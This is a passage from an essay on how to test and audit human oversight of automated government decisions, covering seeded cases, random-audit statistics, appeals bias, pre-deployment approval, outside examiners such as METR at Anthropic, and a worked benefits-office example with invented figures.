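of all decisions. Suppose an audit has put the machine's accuracy at 95%, and clerks reverse 80% of planted errors and 2% of planted correct decisions. They should then override about 6% of real decisions. If they override only 2%, they may have learned to recognise the planted cases and stopped reading the others.

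Reviewers may also be afraid to disagree with the system. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Seeded cases could have shown that those advisers weren't correcting errors, but someone would have had to ask them to find out why.

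Review time can expose batch signing like Cigna's, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will leave the file open and do something else. The EDPS's checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, which is harder to evade.

An office can check whether reviewers are losing their skills by regularly giving them old cases with known answers and hiding the machine's output. Reviewers who still do well with the machine but increasingly badly without it are becoming dependent on it. The EDPS illustrates the danger with Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots, who had too little training in flying manually in such conditions, didn't recognise that the aircraft was stalling. Sessions without the machine take reviewers away from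 their queue, and there is little evidence that a few a year would preserve their skills, but they would show when those skills had been lost.

### Random audits

Checks on reviewers can't reveal errors in cases that never reach a reviewer. To find those errors, the deployer needs to pick real decisions at random from these cases and have somebody investigate them properly.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an office that finds no errors in 300 random cases can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is under 1%. More generally, if it finds no errors in *n* random cases, it can say with the same confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

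This is true only if the auditors can recognise an error. If they notice only half of the errors, 300 clean cases support "under 2%". If they have only the same misleading file as the clerk, the cases are very weak evidence. Auditors therefore need time and independent information, such as the payroll records that HMRC's staff lacked, or a telephone call to the claimant. They should also decide before they see the clerk's answer. The office can plant errors in the audit sample to measure how many the auditors find.

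At an hour per case, 300 cases take one person about two months. The number of cases checked matters much more than their share of all decisions, so the EDPS's example of a 10% sample is a poor rule. For an office that makes 500 decisions a year, 10% is 50 cases, and finding no errors in 50 cases supports only the claim that the error rate is under 6%. For DWP's advances, 10% would be 140,000 cases a year, which would take one auditor more than 80 years to check.

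The overall error rate can also be low when one group is treated badly. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, and the software gets 10% of their cases wrong but everyone else's right, the overall error rate is 0.5%. A sample of 300 then has about a 22% chance of containing no errors. To support "under 1%" for the self-employed, the office needs about 300 cases from that group, all without errors. It can draw extra cases from groups it is concerned about, as the EDPS suggests, as long as it corrects for the extra cases when calculating the overall rate.

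The audit's results stop being valid when the software or the claimants change. As the EDPS points out, an audit comes after the decision, so the harm may already have happened, and the audit doesn't directly help people whose cases the auditors didn't select.

### Appeals

An appeal can correct a decision for the person it harms. It also supplies information that no auditor would think to look for. For example, the claimant may know that a payslip belongs to someone else with the same name. An office has to run an appeals system anyway, so recording the reason for each successful appeal takes little extra work.

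The number of successful appeals is a bad measure of the error rate. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 people with good internet access and 100 without it, and 50 of the first group appeal but only 5 of the second. If every appeal succeeds, the office will find ten times as many errors among people with good internet access, although it made the same number in both groups. If it then retrains its software on the corrections, the software will improve mainly for people who were already able to appeal.

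Few people appeal when a mistake benefits them, so a deployer can learn almost nothing about wrong approvals from appeals. The number of appeals may fall because decisions have improved or because a longer form discourages people from appealing. The EDPS recommends simple appeals, anonymous reporting, and telling people what changed because of their feedback. These measures would reduce the bias in which decisions get appealed, but a deployer can measure that bias only by also auditing refusals that nobody appealed.

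### Approval before use

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm and its oversight to the public before using it. Unlike the checks above, this doesn't depend on someone wanting to know the answer. An agency would first have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm. The more the decision depends on discretion in individual cases, and the less well tested the algorithm is, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. Green would ban some applications, including police use of facial recognition.

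The agency would then test the planned human oversight in experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff who would do the work. It could adopt the algorithm only if the algorithm and human oversight together improved decisions, and it would have to keep monitoring overrides afterwards. Green models local public approval on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the existing American procedure for regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

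Such a review could expose problems that no test of a clerk would reveal. Green wants evidence that an agency can measure the outcome it cares about, so DWP would have to explain why a clerk's refusal counts as proof of fraud. But the argument for this remedy is weaker than the argument for seeded cases. Green cites experiments showing that human oversight often fails, but relies mainly on precedents to support public approval. The Cambridge ordinance shows that a city can adopt such a procedure, but not that it leads to better decisions.

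In its 2025 report, the EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment, and calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. Its 2026 checklist covers much of the report, including error detection rates, independent audits, and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisals. The EDPS designed the checklist for self-assessment by EU institutions, not as a test of compliance. It has no pass mark, so an office can tick the box for measuring error detection even if its reviewers catch only 10% of planted errors.

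Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that a regulator can do much better, because paperwork doesn't show whether a reviewer can overrule the machine when necessary. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes that a provider can prove this only by promising to pay if the reviewer fails. This seems too pessimistic for decisions with a known right answer, because a regulator could test reviewers with its own seeded cases, much as covert testers bring real prohibited items to an airport.

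### Outside examiners

A regulator that sees only what a deployer submits will miss whatever the deployer leaves out. One remedy is to put examiners inside the organisation. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six examiners received company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

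Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about the company's safety work could help malicious users or competitors, so Anthropic lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The update says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves. Outside review may also improve what a company publishes about itself. After reviewing part of an Anthropic risk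 report in May, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

Before Anthropic announced its plan in September, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

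These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. Anthropic's chief executive compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave. The arrangement is still better than relying on the company's own account, and public agencies could avoid its worst weakness by giving examiners a legal right of access. An examiner with that right could repeat the audit of the hospital algorithm without depending on the hospital's goodwill.

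### Whether institutional review comes too late

The main objection to institutional review is that it is slow, open to capture, and no help to someone a machine wrongly refuses today, such as a claimant who needs money for food before the next annual audit.

Reviewing a system before launch is slow, and delaying a good system harms the people it would have helped. But software can spread a mistake very quickly, as Robodebt did. Before that scheme started, investigators could have tried income averaging on 300 old cases for which they had payslips. That would have taken a few months and would very probably have shown that the method produced false debts. The length of the review can also depend on the stakes, so a tool that sorts incoming post needn't wait for a council vote.

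Capture is harder to answer, because examiners may want to keep their access and the public may approve of a system that mistreats benefit claimants. The EDPS discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased or incompetent, with limited terms for examiners and published test results. Publishing raw counts would help, since an examiner can soften a summary more easily than explain away 150 wrong refusals in a sample of 300. None of these measures protects unpopular claimants if the majority sees the figures and doesn't care, so they need rights they can enforce in court.

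The objection is right about the person refused today, who needs a quick appeal to someone with the power to pay. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight checks single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system, and compliance oversight enforces legal duties. An appeals officer can release one payment in an afternoon but can't repair the software, while an auditor who may never meet the claimant can find the fault.

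Institutions can connect these jobs by reopening old decisions. When an appeal or audit reveals a fault, the agency should search for everyone else affected by the same fault. Under Robodebt, this duty would have extended the early tribunal rulings to hundreds of thousands of people who had never complained.

### A benefits office with these checks

Suppose a benefits office receives 500,000 requests for advances a year. As at DWP, a model flags some of them, here 20,000, and clerks who can't see the scores decide whether to pay. The office mixes in 5,000 requests chosen at random from those the model rated low-risk. At 20 minutes each, the 25,000 requests are work for about five clerks. Before the office starts, it publishes its test results and a parliamentary committee approves the system for one year.

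The office then runs these checks, with invented results:

| Check | Cases a year | Hours a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded honest claims | 500 | 167 | Clerks approve 475 |
| Seeded fraudulent claims | 250 | 83 | Clerks refuse 200 |
| Audit of flagged requests that clerks refused | 300 | 300 | 150 claimants were honest |
| Audit of requests paid without a clerk | 300 | 300 | No fraud found |

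The checks take 850 hours, about a tenth of the time the clerks spend on real requests. Preparing the seeded cases would add to that. The clerks never see the model's verdict, so the office doesn't need a separate record of their first judgement.

The clerks refused 2,500 of the 20,000 flagged requests. On the seeded cases, they refused 5% of honest claims and 80% of fraudulent ones. If they did the same with real requests, and *h* of the flagged claimants were honest, then

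0.05*h* + 0.8(20,000 − *h*) = 2,500

which gives *h* = 18,000. The clerks would have wrongly refused 5% of those people, or 900, which is 36% of all their refusals. But the audit suggests that half of the refusals were wrong, or about 1,250.

The two results are closer than they look. If the clerks approve about 93% of honest claims instead of 95%, the seeded cases also imply that about half of the refusals are wrong. A sample of 500 can't reliably detect a difference of two percentage points, but because nearly all the flagged claimants are honest, that difference means several hundred more wrong refusals a year. The office should therefore use the audit to estimate how many people the office harms, and the seeded cases to see whether its clerks are getting better or worse.

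Of the 150 honest people in the audit, 30 had appealed. If that rate is typical and the appeals succeed, the office will see only about 250 successful appeals a year for 1,250 wrong refusals. The audit of automatic payments found no fraud, but this only supports a fraud rate under 1%. With 475,000 payments, that could still mean about 4,750 fraudulent ones, more than the model flagged. To support a rate under 0.1%, the auditors would have to check 3,000 payments and find no fraud.

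Suppose the auditors discover that 60 of the 150 honest claimants had recently moved, and that their new addresses didn't match their banks' records. The office can give clerks access to tenancy records, reopen every refusal with the same mismatch, and plant new cases like these to see whether clerks now get them right. An outside examiner draws the audit samples, so that a manager whose bonus depends on savings can't choose them. Anyone a clerk refuses can get a second decision within a day from another clerk, who hears from the claimant but doesn't see the first decision.

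At the end of the year, the committee has to decide whether to renew its approval. According to the audit, the clerks stopped about 1,250 fraudulent advances and refused about 1,250 honest people. More sampling can't determine whether stopping that much fraud justifies refusing that many honest people, so the committee has to make that judgement itself and defend it to the people who were refused.
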